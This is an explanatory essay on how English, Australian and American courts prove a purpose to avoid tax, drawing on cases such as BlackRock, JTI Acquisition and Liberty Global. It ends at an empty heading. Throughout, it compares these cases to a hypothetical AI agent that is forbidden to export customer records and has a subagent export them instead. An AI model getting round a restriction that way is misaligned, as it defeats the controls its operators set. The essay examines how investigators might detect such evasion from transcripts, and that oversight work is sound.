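# How courts prove intent to evade, and whether an AI's purpose could be proved the same way

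## What has to be proved when a rule turns on purpose

Many legal rules forbid people to use an intermediary to get a result that the law denies them directly. Tax statutes, tax treaties and laws that protect creditors contain such rules, and many apply only if the person used the intermediary for that purpose. Judges in these fields have long experience working out a person's purpose. A similar question can arise about AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, and the people responsible for the first agent may need to know why.

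The standard example from tax law involves withholding tax, which a payer deducts from interest, dividends or royalties before sending them abroad. Countries sign treaties that reduce or remove this tax for each other's residents. Suppose an investor lives in a country with no tax treaties and owns bonds from several countries that charge withholding tax. The investor sets up a subsidiary in a country with many tax treaties and transfers the bonds to it. The subsidiary collects the interest free of withholding tax, pays little or no tax in its own country, and lends the money to the investor. At a withholding rate of 20%, interest of £100 would reach the investor as £80 directly and as £100 through the subsidiary.

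Lawyers call such a subsidiary a conduit. The example comes from a report by the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose model treaty underlies most bilateral tax treaties. Lord Justice Snowden used the example to show what a treaty's anti-abuse clause is meant to catch in *The Commissioners for HMRC v Burlington Loan Management DAC* (2026), an English Court of Appeal case involving HMRC, the UK tax authority.

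In a hypothetical case, a company has an AI agent that answers questions from its customer database, and it forbids the agent to export records. The agent can start a subagent, which nobody has forbidden to export them. The agent tells the subagent to export the records and gets the file back. No incident that investigators have examined in detail so far has depended on a handover of this kind. But as in the bond case, an actor that may not do something uses an intermediary that can, and the result comes back to the actor.

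Either arrangement can be innocent. A financial group may own a subsidiary in a treaty country because its bond traders work there, and subsidiaries ordinarily pay dividends to their parents. An independent company in the treaty country may buy the same bonds and count on the same exemption when it decides what to pay. Snowden saw no abuse in that, because the treaty grants the exemption to this kind of buyer to encourage capital to move. Developers often divide work among agents so that each holds only the permissions its own job needs. If the company built the subagent to handle exports and meant the first agent to send requests to it, the handover is part of the system's design, even though its log could be identical to the log of a handover meant to evade a restriction.

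A legislature could ban the structure outright, but the ban would also affect people who use it honestly. It could also rely on a formal condition, such as the treaty clause in *Burlington*, which exempts only the "beneficial owner" of the interest. That clause stops an investor who transfers bare legal title and keeps the economic right. It misses an investor who gives the bonds outright to a subsidiary and later takes the money back as a dividend or a loan repayment, but rules about purpose cover that case.

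In both examples, evading a rule means getting round it by indirect means. Tax lawyers use the word more narrowly, to mean illegal concealment such as hiding income. They call it avoidance when someone uses lawful forms to escape a tax. An investor who sets up a conduit and reports everything accurately is avoiding tax in that sense, but may still fall foul of a purpose rule.

### Purpose, motive, knowledge and effect

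A purpose is the result an actor is trying to bring about. The motive is the reason the actor wants that result. An effect is anything the act causes, whether or not the actor wants it. An actor can know for certain that an effect will follow even when causing it is not the purpose.

Lord Brightman, a judge in the House of Lords, gave an example in 1983 that English courts still use. A medical consultant flies to the South of France to treat a patient who is also a friend, and stays in the friend's house for a week. The week in the South of France is one of his purposes if it is a reason for the trip, however minor, but only an unavoidable effect if he goes solely to treat his patient.

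Purpose is harder to distinguish from motive. In *Fisher v HMRC* (2021), which Snowden discussed in *Burlington*, a family had moved its telephone betting business to Gibraltar, where duty on bets was much lower. A competitor that had already moved was taking its customers. One tribunal thought that the purpose was to save the business and that escaping the duty was only the means. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Hardly anyone avoids tax for its own sake, so nearly every taxpayer could escape the rule by showing that the avoidance served some further goal. (The Supreme Court later reversed the decision on other grounds.) In a 1968 case, by contrast, the judge thought it an abuse of language to say that a bank bought securities in order to obtain a tax advantage merely because it had counted on the advantage when it set its price. Snowden found the two judgments hard to reconcile and left the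 point open, so English law has not settled when a means counts as a purpose.

Knowledge is easier to separate. The tribunal that first heard *Burlington* refused to treat a seller's knowledge that its buyer would rely on a treaty as a purpose of using that treaty. The database example has an equivalent. The agent's record might show that it had read, before the handover, that the subagent was free of the export bar. That would resemble knowledge, and it would leave open whether the freedom was the reason for the handover. (Whether an AI agent can have a purpose at all is a separate question.)

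### Evidence, burden and standard

Direct evidence is a statement of the fact in issue, such as an email in which a director writes that a subsidiary exists to escape tax. Circumstantial evidence consists of facts from which a court infers another fact. For example, the subsidiary may have no staff, its owner may have formed it a week before the first interest payment, and the money may leave on the day it arrives. Purpose cases depend heavily on circumstantial evidence because few people admit such a purpose in writing, and those who testify about their own aims have a stake in the outcome.

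The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so it matters most where records are thin. In *Burlington*, HMRC bore the burden. Australian law puts it on the taxpayer who disputes an assessment, and the statute in *Fisher* likewise required the taxpayer to show that avoiding tax had not been a purpose.

The standard of proof sets how sure a court must be. Civil courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. American courts also use a standard between the two, "clear and convincing" evidence, for some civil allegations such as fraud. Disputes over tax avoidance are civil and a prosecution for tax evasion is criminal, so the same documents might be enough for a tax tribunal to find purpose but not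 for a criminal court to convict.

### Subjective tests

A subjective test asks what the actor actually aimed at. English tax law mostly uses this kind, and its fullest modern statement is in the Court of Appeal's *BlackRock v HMRC* (2024), which concerned an asset manager's claim to deduct interest on $4 billion of loans within its own group. Lady Justice Falk drew six propositions from the earlier cases, and Snowden repeated them in *Burlington*. In paraphrase:

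1. Except in obvious cases, the court has to inquire into what the actor subjectively intended.
2. Purpose differs from effect, and even an inevitable effect may be no part of the purpose.
3. Intentions can extend beyond the motives a person is conscious of.
4. A motive may differ from the purpose.
5. Some results are so bound up with an activity that they must be a purpose of it, unless they are merely incidental.
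6. The tribunal that hears the evidence decides what the purpose was, and the decision maker's own answer does not settle it.

The first and last of these seem slightly at odds, because the question is about a person's state of mind, yet that person's own account does not settle it. Falk accepted a colleague's suggestion that the sensible starting point is to ask why the person did it. For a company, that means asking about the people who made the decision, who are normally the directors unless somebody bypassed them or they were acting on instructions. The inquiry also has to address the right act. Falk criticised a tribunal for confusing the purpose for which a company existed with its purpose in entering into the loans. Anyone asking why an AI agent delegated a task would need to make a similar distinction, because the reason a subagent exists may differ from the reason for a particular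 handover.

An appeal court will rarely overturn a tribunal's finding about purpose. To do so, it needs to identify a flaw, such as a gap in logic or a failure to consider something material. Two tribunals could therefore reach opposite conclusions on similar evidence, and both findings could survive appeal.

Propositions three and five come from *Mallalieu v Drummond* (1983), the case in which Brightman gave his example of the doctor. Mallalieu, a barrister, claimed a tax deduction for replacing and cleaning the dark clothes she wore in court. The law allowed a deduction only for money spent "wholly and exclusively" for her profession, so any second purpose would defeat the claim. The commissioners accepted that the clothes were not to her taste, that she would not have bought them if not for her work, and that she had not thought about warmth or decency when she bought them. They still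 decided that she had two purposes, one professional and one personal. Two courts reversed their decision, and the House of Lords restored it. Brightman thought it "inescapable" that one of her purposes was to have the clothing she needed as a human being, whether or not she had thought about it. Lord Elwyn-Jones dissented. He thought the commissioners had accepted her evidence about her actual purpose and could not then disregard it.

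If courts read *Mallalieu* broadly, every certain consequence would become a purpose, and the doctor would count as having gone to France partly for a holiday. The tribunal in *BlackRock* came close to that reading when it reasoned that tax relief was one of the company's main purposes because relief follows inevitably from a loan of that kind. Falk held that this was an error of law, because Parliament chose to offer relief for interest and cannot have meant to withdraw it from everyone who borrows with the relief in mind. On her account, only *some* inevitable results count as purposes. Mallalieu would have had to accept, if asked, that she intended her clothes to keep her warm and decent, whereas the doctor could honestly deny having gone to France for the Riviera.

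Judges can draw that line for clothes because they already know that everyone needs to be dressed. Nobody has equally secure knowledge of what AI agents need or want, so a *Mallalieu* inference about an agent would have much weaker support.

### Objective tests

An objective test asks what purpose a reasonable observer would conclude from the facts. Australia's general rule against tax avoidance, Part IVA of its Income Tax Assessment Act, is a developed example. Section 177D, in the text on AustLII's *Income Tax Assessment Act 1936* (1936), asks whether "it would be concluded" that someone entered into or carried out a scheme for the purpose of obtaining a tax benefit. It lists eight matters to consider:

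- the manner in which the person entered into the scheme or carried it out
- its form and its substance
- its timing and duration
- the tax result it would achieve if Part IVA did not apply
- any change in the taxpayer's financial position
- any change in the financial position of people connected with the taxpayer
- any other consequence for any of them
- the nature of those connections

If a person had several purposes, the tax purpose must be the dominant one. In *Minerva Financial Group Pty Ltd v Commissioner of Taxation* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia asked what a reasonable person would conclude about the person's purpose.

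In *Hart* (2004), a couple borrowed A$298,000, partly to buy a new home and partly to refinance their old one, which they planned to let. Only the interest on the second part was tax-deductible. Their lender offered a product called the Wealth Optimiser, which split the loan in two and let them put every repayment towards the home. The home loan shrank quickly while deductible interest built up on the other. A lower court held that their dominant purpose was to finance two houses, but the High Court of Australia reversed the decision. Justices Gummow and Hayne agreed that the couple had borrowed to finance two houses, but said that this described why they had acted, and section 177D does not "even permit" an inquiry into subjective motives. They concluded from the matters listed in the section that only the tax consequences explained the terms of the loan. To do so, they had to compare the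 loan with another way of borrowing the same money, which was easy because the lender's agent had given customers worked examples comparing the two.

Judges who apply the list can still disagree, as those of the High Court of Australia did in *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025). Two American companies in the PepsiCo group licensed their brands to Schweppes Australia, which made and sold the drinks. The contracts set a price for concentrate and no royalty for the brands. Schweppes paid an Australian member of the group, which passed almost all the money to an affiliate in Singapore. The tax commissioner argued that part of the price was really a royalty, on which the American companies owed withholding tax. If that argument failed, he relied on the diverted profits tax, a newer rule for large multinationals. That rule uses the same eight matters and adds others, including any foreign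 tax saved, but requires only that saving tax was *a* principal purpose, which is a lower threshold than a dominant purpose. PepsiCo won by four judges to three. The majority decided the case on the ground that there was no tax benefit, so its remarks on purpose do not bind later courts, though they are still instructive when read with the minority's.

| Matter | The three dissenting judges | The four judges in the majority |
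|---|---|---|
| How the parties made the deal | The group's long-standing franchise model gave PepsiCo only slight support, since nobody explained in detail why the group was using this pricing in 2009 | Independent businesses bargained at arm's length, on an established commercial model |
| Form and substance | The contract priced concentrate alone, but the money also paid for the brands | The price of concentrate paid for concentrate and nothing else, so form and substance matched |
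| Australian tax saved | Not large beside the total payments, but large enough to count | About 1% of the payments, a negligible sum for such businesses |
| US tax saved | Pointed towards a tax purpose | Pointed towards a tax purpose |

The outcome depended almost entirely on the second row. Two judges in the lower court had also ruled for PepsiCo, but said they would have found the forbidden purpose if the price had included a royalty. Once a judge had decided what the money was for, the conclusion about purpose more or less followed. Because the test was objective, the argument was about how to describe a contract correctly rather than what was in the taxpayer's mind.

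It did not exclude reasons entirely, either. The dissenting judges came close to asking what the companies were thinking. They held it against PepsiCo that the companies, which bore the burden of proof and alone had access to the facts, had offered only vague evidence of why they priced things as they did.

A single judge can also read too much into a list like this. In *Merchant v Commissioner of Taxation* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia considered a family trust that had sold shares, at a loss of about A$57 million, to a pension fund controlled by the same man. The loss could offset an expected gain on another sale. The trial judge found a dominant tax purpose, and two of the three appeal judges saw no error in that finding. The third, Justice Logan, found several purposes and thought none was dominant. He warned that it is easy to notice a welcome tax result and infer a dominant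 purpose from it, especially when the taxpayer's exchanges with advisers mention the benefit.

International tax treaties now use a test that falls between the two kinds, called the principal purpose test. *The Signalling Function of Article 29(9) of the OECD Model* (2020) traces it to that article of the 2017 model treaty. The test denies a treaty benefit if it is "reasonable to conclude" from all the relevant facts that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless granting it would accord with the object and purpose of the treaty. The test refers to the purposes of the arrangement, whereas the older clause in *Burlington* referred to the purposes of "any person concerned".

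Kluwer Tax Blog (2018) explains that the authority need not prove that the motive was present, because a reasonable conclusion after an objective analysis of the facts is enough. It quotes one commentator who feared that the subjective element would lose all independent significance. Opinions also differ on who has to prove what. *Tax Treaties and Abuse* (2022) assigns the subjective element to the tax authority and gives the taxpayer a burden on the exception. *The Signalling Function* takes the more radical view that the article gives no independent ground for refusing a benefit and only reminds courts to interpret treaties in the light of their purpose. In *Burlington*, the Court of Appeal reached something like the exception by interpretation. It held that to "take advantage" of a treaty means to obtain its benefit in a way contrary to the treaty's object and purpose, so a tax authority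 can lose even if it proves that a company wanted the benefit.

American federal law tests a transaction's economic effect and the taxpayer's purpose separately, and the transaction must pass both tests. Under the economic substance doctrine, the government can disregard a transaction that complies with the letter of the tax code but achieves only a tax saving. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez) traces the doctrine to *Gregory v. Helvering*, and Congress wrote it into the code in 2010. A transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose apart from that tax (The Tax Adviser, 2010). The government can therefore win without addressing the taxpayer's intent if the transaction did not meaningfully change the taxpayer's position.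 It can also win when the position did change, if the taxpayer had no substantial purpose apart from the tax.

So an objective test can be met without proving what anyone was thinking. An investigator could ask comparable questions about the database example. Did the subagent contribute anything besides not being subject to the bar? Did the agent delegate similar jobs when no bar applied, and did the exported file come straight back to it? This would extend the Australian method well beyond anything an Australian court has decided. The split in *PepsiCo* also suggests that the answers would depend a good deal on how the investigator first described the handover.

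### AI agents and the records they leave

An AI agent is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes what text should come next. Ordinary software around the model gives it instructions and a set of tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a database connection. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the task ends, sometimes after hundreds of steps.

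An agent usually delegates the same way, by calling a tool. It writes an instruction, and the software starts a second model, often another copy of the same one, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. This subagent works through its own cycle and sends back a report. It may have seen nothing of the first agent's task except what the first agent wrote, so it can carry out a forbidden step while its own record shows no sign of the rule.

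The transcript is the full record of what an agent was told, wrote, did and got back. When one agent delegates to another, each has its own transcript, and the permissions that the software enforced may appear in neither. Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and this chain of thought is part of the transcript. It reads like a person thinking aloud, but researchers disagree about how faithfully it reflects the computation behind the action. Some developers show customers only a summary of it.

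As the network processes each fragment of text, it computes internal numbers called activations. These depend on the particular text, unlike the network's weights, which are set in training and stay the same from one task to the next. A large model produces an enormous number of activations for every word, and software normally discards them straight away. Anyone who has the weights and the complete text that the model read can recompute them later, with small numerical differences. A customer who uses the model over the internet usually doesn't have the weights, and won't have the complete text either if the developer withholds the chain of thought.

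## Documents, messages and witnesses

A dispute about a company's purpose usually starts with a request for documents, often years before anyone testifies. The company holds nearly all the evidence, and the tax authority may begin with little more than a tax return.

### How the evidence is obtained

In the UK, HMRC can send a taxpayer a written notice under Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008 demanding any information or document, including emails and drafts, that it reasonably needs to check the taxpayer's position. It can send a similar notice to a third party, such as an adviser, but it normally needs the taxpayer's agreement or a tribunal's approval.

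The American equivalent is the summons, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can use to demand documents or testimony under oath. If the recipient refuses, the IRS has to ask a federal court to enforce the summons. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Powell* (1964), the IRS must show that its investigation has a legitimate purpose, that the material may be relevant, that it does not already have the material and that it has followed the required procedures. It does not need probable cause to suspect wrongdoing.

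Once a case is in an American federal court, discovery lets each side demand any relevant document from the other that is not privileged, if the burden is proportionate to the case. Each side can also send the other a list of statements to admit or deny, and an admission normally settles the point for that case. In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness under oath before the trial, usually for up to seven hours, while a reporter takes down every word. If the witness tells a different story at trial, the lawyer can read the earlier answer back.

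English civil courts generally make a party disclose documents that harm its case as well as those that help it. But in the First-tier Tribunal, which hears most British tax disputes first, each side has to list only the documents it means to rely on, unless the tribunal orders more. HMRC therefore depends heavily on the documents it obtained earlier through its notices.

England has no routine depositions either. A witness signs a written statement, usually drafted with a lawyer's help, and then faces cross-examination at the hearing. Opposing counsel confronts the witness with documents and suggests a different account. Counsel who wants the court to disbelieve the witness on some point must normally challenge the witness on it first, so that the witness can answer.

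### Privilege and missing records

Some of the most revealing documents never reach the court, because legal privilege lets clients withhold confidential exchanges with their lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, as well as many documents prepared for litigation. The rule exists so that people can speak frankly to their lawyers, but it leaves a serious gap in the evidence of purpose, because clients often explain what they want to achieve when they ask for advice.

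The gap is smaller when the adviser is an accountant. In *Prudential* (2013), the UK Supreme Court refused to extend legal advice privilege to accountants' tax advice, even where a lawyer could have given the same advice. American law gives the clients of authorised tax practitioners a limited privilege, which does not apply in criminal cases or to written advice that promotes a tax shelter.

Companies also assess their own tax positions in writing, and American courts have disagreed about whether the government may see these assessments. Textron, an industrial conglomerate, had entered into leasing deals of a kind that the IRS regarded as tax shelters, and the IRS issued a summons for its tax accrual workpapers. These spreadsheets listed the debatable items on Textron's return and gave the company's estimate of its percentage chance of winning on each in court, so that it could set aside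 reserves in its accounts. Textron relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material that a party prepares in anticipation of litigation. In 2009 the federal appeals court for the First Circuit ruled for the IRS by three votes to two, because Textron had prepared the papers to support its accounts and not for use in a lawsuit. The dissenters thought that a company estimating its chances in court was plainly anticipating litigation. A year later, another federal appeals court took a more protective view in a dispute over papers held by the accountancy firm Deloitte.

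Even when the IRS wins access to such papers, they are only indirect evidence of the company's purpose. An estimate that a tax position would probably fail shows that the company knew of the risk, but not why it did the deal.

Privilege also has an exception for crime and fraud. A client who consults a lawyer in order to commit a fraud cannot keep the exchange secret, even if the lawyer suspects nothing. But the other side has to show the client's wrongful aim before it can see the papers that would best prove it. American judges deal with this by reading the papers privately once the other side has given a reasonable factual basis for its suspicion.

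Lawful tax planning does not normally trigger the exception, but moving assets away from creditors can. In *Barclays Bank v Eustice* (1995), the English Court of Appeal found a strong preliminary case that a debtor had transferred assets for less than they were worth to defeat his bank's claims. It ordered him to disclose the legal advice he had taken on the transfers.

If a party destroys or withholds evidence, a court may infer that the evidence was unfavourable. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. Since the goldsmith would not produce them, the judge told the jury to assume that they were the finest that would fit the setting. Courts still draw such inferences. Since 2015, however, American federal courts have been able to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party intended to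 deprive its opponent of them. Carelessness can bring only milder remedies. A court may therefore need proof of why a party destroyed its records before it can presume what they showed about the party's earlier purpose.

### The company in the middle: *BlackRock*

In 2009 BlackRock, the asset manager, bought the worldwide business of Barclays Global Investors for about $13.5 billion. To hold the American part, it formed three Delaware companies, which the Court of Appeal called LLC4, LLC5 and LLC6. LLC6 bought the business. LLC4 could have passed all the funds directly to LLC6, but it put most of them into LLC5, partly as $4 billion of loans, and LLC5 used them to buy preference shares in LLC6. Unlike the other two, LLC5 was managed from London, which made it subject to UK corporation tax.

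LLC5 could claim UK tax deductions for the interest on its loans. The dividends it received were exempt, so it had no taxable income to set the deductions against, and it gave the resulting losses to BlackRock's profitable British companies free of charge. The loans did not count for US tax because the three companies had chosen to be disregarded for tax there.

BlackRock's tax department had asked Ernst & Young where in the group to place debt, and the firm suggested a British company because of the UK's "generous tax regime for interest deductions". At first, the plan was for this company to own the American business itself. The planners then worried, among other things, that an American regulator might object to a UK resident controlling a US bank. They added a third company and gave LLC4 90% of the votes in LLC6. LLC5 had the right to most of the dividends but no control over whether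 LLC6 paid them.

Four executives based in the UK became LLC5's directors. Nigel Fleming, a senior BlackRock tax executive, sent three of them a briefing note in October and met them in November, mainly to explain the UK rules on deducting interest. The fourth, Richard Kushel, chaired the group's international business and was already involved in the purchase. He had planned to join the board meeting by telephone because of Thanksgiving. After hearing that it was "important for UK tax purposes", he attended in London on a new date, 30 November, the day before the purchase completed. The meeting took about 45 minutes.

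The minutes contain evidence for both sides. Fleming told the directors that the company was part of arrangements to make the purchase tax-efficiently, and that the structure would produce interest deductions of $50 million to $70 million a year. He also told them that the main purpose was to complete a purchase from a third party and that no tax avoidance was involved. He said they had to decide whether the loans were viable for LLC5 without counting any UK tax advantage.

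Kushel gave evidence about ten years later. He could not remember the details of the meeting but had no reason to think that he had ignored Fleming's advice. He said that the purchase mattered most to him and that efficiencies such as the tax saving were secondary. He said the loans would have gone ahead even if the tax benefit had vanished at the last minute, because it was too late to change the structure. He confirmed that there had been no reasonable possibility of LLC5 refusing. The First-tier Tribunal found both him and Fleming credible and truthful.

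That tribunal nevertheless found a tax purpose, through faulty reasoning about inevitable results that Lady Justice Falk later corrected. Her correction left the testimony that the tribunal had accepted. HMRC had never put it to Kushel that he must have been thinking about tax, or that he wanted the tax advantage. Falk thought sending the case back would unfairly give HMRC a second chance to question him, so the Court of Appeal decided the point itself on the existing evidence.

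It still found that obtaining a tax advantage was a main purpose of the loans. Falk asked why LLC5 had borrowed the money, and only tax explained LLC5's place in the structure. An American group buying an American business had no use for a British company in the middle of the chain, especially one with no control. The group had funded every other level only with equity. The directors understood what the loans were for, because their briefings and much of the board meeting had been about tax.

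Falk could believe Kushel and still reach this result. The directors had set tax aside when they asked whether the deal was good for LLC5, and it was, since the expected dividends comfortably exceeded the interest. But that question was separate from why LLC5 was borrowing at all. Falk also gave no weight to what would have happened if the tax benefit had disappeared, because everyone still expected to receive it.

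The court accepted that LLC5 also had a commercial purpose, which was to earn its expected profit. But LLC5 had to be profitable for the tax authority to accept the amount of its debt, and Falk thought the profit was, for the group, a by-product of the tax planning. She attributed all the interest to the tax purpose, and BlackRock lost the whole deduction.

No director had written that the aim was to save tax. The documents showed why the planners had added LLC5 and what the directors had heard about it, and the court inferred the rest from the lack of any other explanation. *Firm Foundations*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Slaughter and May, suggests that many advisers would have expected the structure to succeed when BlackRock set it up, because it financed a genuine purchase from an outsider.

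### Franker messages: *JTI Acquisition*

Two months later the Court of Appeal decided a similar case with much franker emails. Lord Justice Newey (2024), in *JTI Acquisition Company (2011) Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC*, described how an American maker of mining machinery agreed in May 2011 to buy a Texas manufacturer for $1.1 billion. On 2 June Deloitte presented a nine-step plan. A new British company would take over the purchase and borrow $550 million of the price, at interest, from its American parent. The following weeks left an unusually full record:

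- On 3 June the group's vice president of tax estimated that the UK tax saved in the first full year would be about 13 times Deloitte's fee.
- On 7 June he sent the future directors a "Tax Planning Matrix", with a schedule that put the UK saving at $6.325 million a year.
- On 8 June an accountant in the British business wrote that the plan appeared to be "solely for tax planning".
- On 10 June a member of the tax department asked for the matrix to be left out of the papers for the first board meeting.
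- On 16 June the group's chief executive wrote to the directors, telling them to consider the purchase on its own merits and ignore any broader benefit to the group.
- On 20 June the board approved the loan and the purchase. A law firm had drafted the minutes in advance.

The First-tier Tribunal treated the last three items as efforts to manage appearances. It found that someone had removed the matrix to get rid of a plain record of the tax motive, and that Deloitte had prompted the chief executive's letter to make it look as if the directors were free to decide. Michael Olsen, the group's chief financial officer and one of the three directors, admitted in evidence that it made no difference whether the matrix was in the board papers, since he had already read and understood it.

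In *BlackRock*, HMRC's counsel did not repeat the omission. She pressed Olsen in several ways on what the loan was for, apart from tax, and the tribunal found his answers vague and unconvincing. It concluded that the company had no commercial purpose in borrowing.

In some ways the company had a better case than LLC5. Its group needed to borrow to pay for the purchase, and the company did buy the Texas business. Newey accepted that another tribunal might have taken a different view of the company's commercial purpose, but he saw no ground for overturning this tribunal's decision. All three directors knew that the group was already committed to the purchase and had added the loan for tax reasons. The tax at stake was about £9 million.

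The judges believed Kushel but not Olsen, yet both companies lost. In each case the judges could establish the scheme's purpose from the planning papers and the directors' knowledge of it from the briefings, so the directors' accounts of their own thinking made little difference to the outcome.

### Records and memory

English judges often explain their preference for documents by citing *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), in which a Portuguese company sued a bank over investment advice. Drawing on psychological research, Mr Justice Leggatt wrote that people partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and that neither vividness nor confidence shows that it is accurate. He thought people were especially unreliable about their own past beliefs, which they revise to fit what they believe now. Litigation makes this worse, because witnesses have a stake in the result and reread the documents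 while lawyers draft their statements.

Leggatt therefore proposed that judges in commercial cases rely little, if at all, on what witnesses remember of meetings and conversations, and base their findings on the documents and on known or probable facts. He still thought cross-examination useful for testing the documents and assessing a witness's motives and working practices. The Court of Appeal later warned, in *Kogan v Martin* (2019), that *Gestmin* does not set a general rule and does not excuse a judge from weighing the testimony.

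*Wroe, Rimmer and Timms v HMRC* shows how this can work when the record is thin. According to *Memories fade but documents are forever*, an account by the law firm Macfarlanes, the three men were directors and shareholders of an engineering company. In 2013 they asked their accountants about a reorganisation that would give a fourth director an equal shareholding. The accountants placed a new holding company above the existing one. Each of the three received a quarter of its ordinary shares and 600,000 preference shares of £1 each. The holding company then bought back the preference shares, so the three men received £1.8 million taxed as capital gains, at 10%, instead of as income.

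Timms testified that the reorganisation had several aims, including a smooth handover when the three retired, and that the tax saving was a bonus. The only record of their purposes from the time was the accountants' letter of advice, which focused on how to take out the £1.8 million without paying income tax. Timms replied that accountants naturally write about tax and that tax had not been his own reason. Counsel also asked him why the company had not given the fourth director more shares and paid the others a dividend. Timms said that nobody had suggested it to him, but the letter showed that the accountants had considered alternatives and preferred a structure that produced capital receipts. The tribunal cited *Gestmin*, gave the letter more weight than his memory, and found that saving income tax was a main purpose.

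Timms had a point about the letter, because advice from an accountant is evidence of what the accountant thought important, and a client can accept it for other reasons. The letter hurt his case mainly because it contradicted what he said about the alternatives. In *Allam*, a case under the same rules, a businessman sold one of his companies to another that he and his wife owned. He too said that the tax saving was incidental, and the tribunal believed him. HMRC argued that he could have used a different transaction that would have cost him more income tax, but the Upper Tribunal said that this does not by itself prove that saving tax was a main purpose. Macfarlanes concludes that HMRC will find a credible witness hard to contradict, since nobody else can testify about that person's motives, but that a witness who cannot explain the documents will rarely persuade a tribunal.

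### An American case built on planning papers

In American cases, documents obtained through discovery can settle the question of purpose before trial. The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) concerned a telecommunications company that found a gap in the 2017 tax reform. Certain profits of a foreign subsidiary were taxable only if the subsidiary had a direct American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. The company and its advisers called this a "last day of year rule/mismatch" in their papers. They devised a four-step plan to exploit the gap, named the plan Project Soy and took it through sixteen versions.

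The company carried out the plan over four days in December 2018. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in a Belgian subsidiary, and in the fourth, the company sold its interest in the subsidiary to its British parent. The company meant the paper earnings to escape tax under the mismatch and to support a deduction that cancelled a taxable gain of $2.4 billion. It later sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

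The government had the planning papers and deposed the company's vice president of group tax strategy, who explained the mismatch. In response to the government's formal requests for admissions, the company conceded that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and served no substantial purpose apart from tax. The trial judge found that the other evidence supported these admissions. The company would probably have struggled to deny its purpose at trial, because its own label for the loophole was in evidence. It instead made the legal argument that the economic substance doctrine was not relevant to transactions that complied with the tax code's mechanical rules.

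Two of the three appeal judges rejected that argument in April 2026. Judge Eid dissented because the statute applies the doctrine only where it is "relevant", and she thought the court had to decide relevance first, as a separate question. The company then asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 17 August in a second ruling, *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), though three of the twelve judges would have agreed to rehear it, so the April decision stands. The United States Tax Court had already adopted Eid's reading in another case in 2025, so American courts still disagree about when the doctrine applies. The company's purpose was not in dispute, because the company had admitted it.

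### Objections to inferring purpose this way

Courts accept that directors' awareness of the tax effects of a large loan proves little by itself, because directors nearly always know about them. Lord Upjohn remarked in *Brebner* (1967) that no sensible businessman pays more tax on a deal than he has to, so choosing the cheaper route does not prove that saving tax was a main object. Falk added that directors who ignored tax relief when deciding how to fund a company might be failing in their duty.

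Judges therefore look for something beyond awareness. In *BlackRock* they relied on the fact that LLC5 had no other function. Newey stated a broader test, under which a company has a tax avoidance purpose if it is trying to play its part in a scheme that its decision makers know was designed to secure a tax advantage. This comes close to treating knowledge as purpose. If a director knows why the planners created the company but votes for the loan for some other reason, the company will still find it hard to avoid a finding that it had a tax avoidance purpose. The main safeguard is that the court must first find, from other evidence, that the scheme was designed to save tax. Falk also stressed that her conclusion depended on the facts of *BlackRock*.

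Another objection is that people who expect a dispute can write their documents for a future judge. Lawyers openly advise on this, as the title of Crowell & Moring's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win* suggests. Such advice may be proper, since a company with a real business reason ought to record it. But because minutes and formal letters can be written with a judge in mind, they are weaker evidence than messages that nobody expected an outsider to read.

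Courts compare the formal papers with the other evidence. In *JTI Acquisition*, the email asking for the matrix to be removed survived, so the attempt to tidy the record became evidence against the company. The Upper Tribunal in *BlackRock* feared that advisers could defeat the law by telling directors to ignore tax. Falk thought that unfair to the board, which had a sound reason to ignore the tax benefit because LLC5 would get none of it. The instruction still did not save the deduction, because she looked at why the group had asked LLC5 to borrow. This method works only if some unguarded record exists and reaches the court. A group that plans by telephone, or entirely through its lawyers, may leave little besides polished minutes, and a judge must then rely much more on timing and the flow of money.

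A group's purpose may also differ from that of the company it uses. The company in *JTI Acquisition* argued that its parent may have chosen it for tax reasons, but that it borrowed because it needed money to buy a business. Newey agreed that the intention of the company's own decision makers is what counts, and that the aims of a wider scheme matter only as far as they help show that intention. The group's aims were relevant to the company's intention because the directors knew what the group wanted and set out to provide it.

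That link is missing if a board simply obeys its parent company. In *Development Securities*, a British property group had subsidiaries in Jersey buy assets for more than they were worth, as part of a plan to increase the group's tax losses. The dispute was over the subsidiaries' tax residence, which depends on where the people who really control a company make its decisions. The First-tier Tribunal found that the Jersey directors had done what the parent company wanted, and the Court of Appeal restored that finding in 2020. Slaughter and May contrast this board with the one in *BlackRock*, which HMRC accepted had made its own decision.

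Newey also thought that if a company goes along with a scheme whatever its purpose, the promoters' intention may be enough for the purpose rule to apply, even if the company does not realise that the aim is to save tax. A group therefore cannot count on escaping the rule by hiding that aim from its subsidiary's directors. No court has yet considered whether the same reasoning applies to AI agents. If it does, a subagent that carries out every request would resemble such a company. Its transcript might contain no reason for the handover, and investigators would have to look for one in the records of the agent that gave the instruction.

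## Timing, money flows and other outward signs

A group that plans by telephone may leave few documents, but moving money or property still leaves evidence of dates, amounts and names. Courts have inferred purpose from such facts for more than four centuries, beginning with cases of debtors who gave away their property before creditors could seize it.

### Twyne's Case

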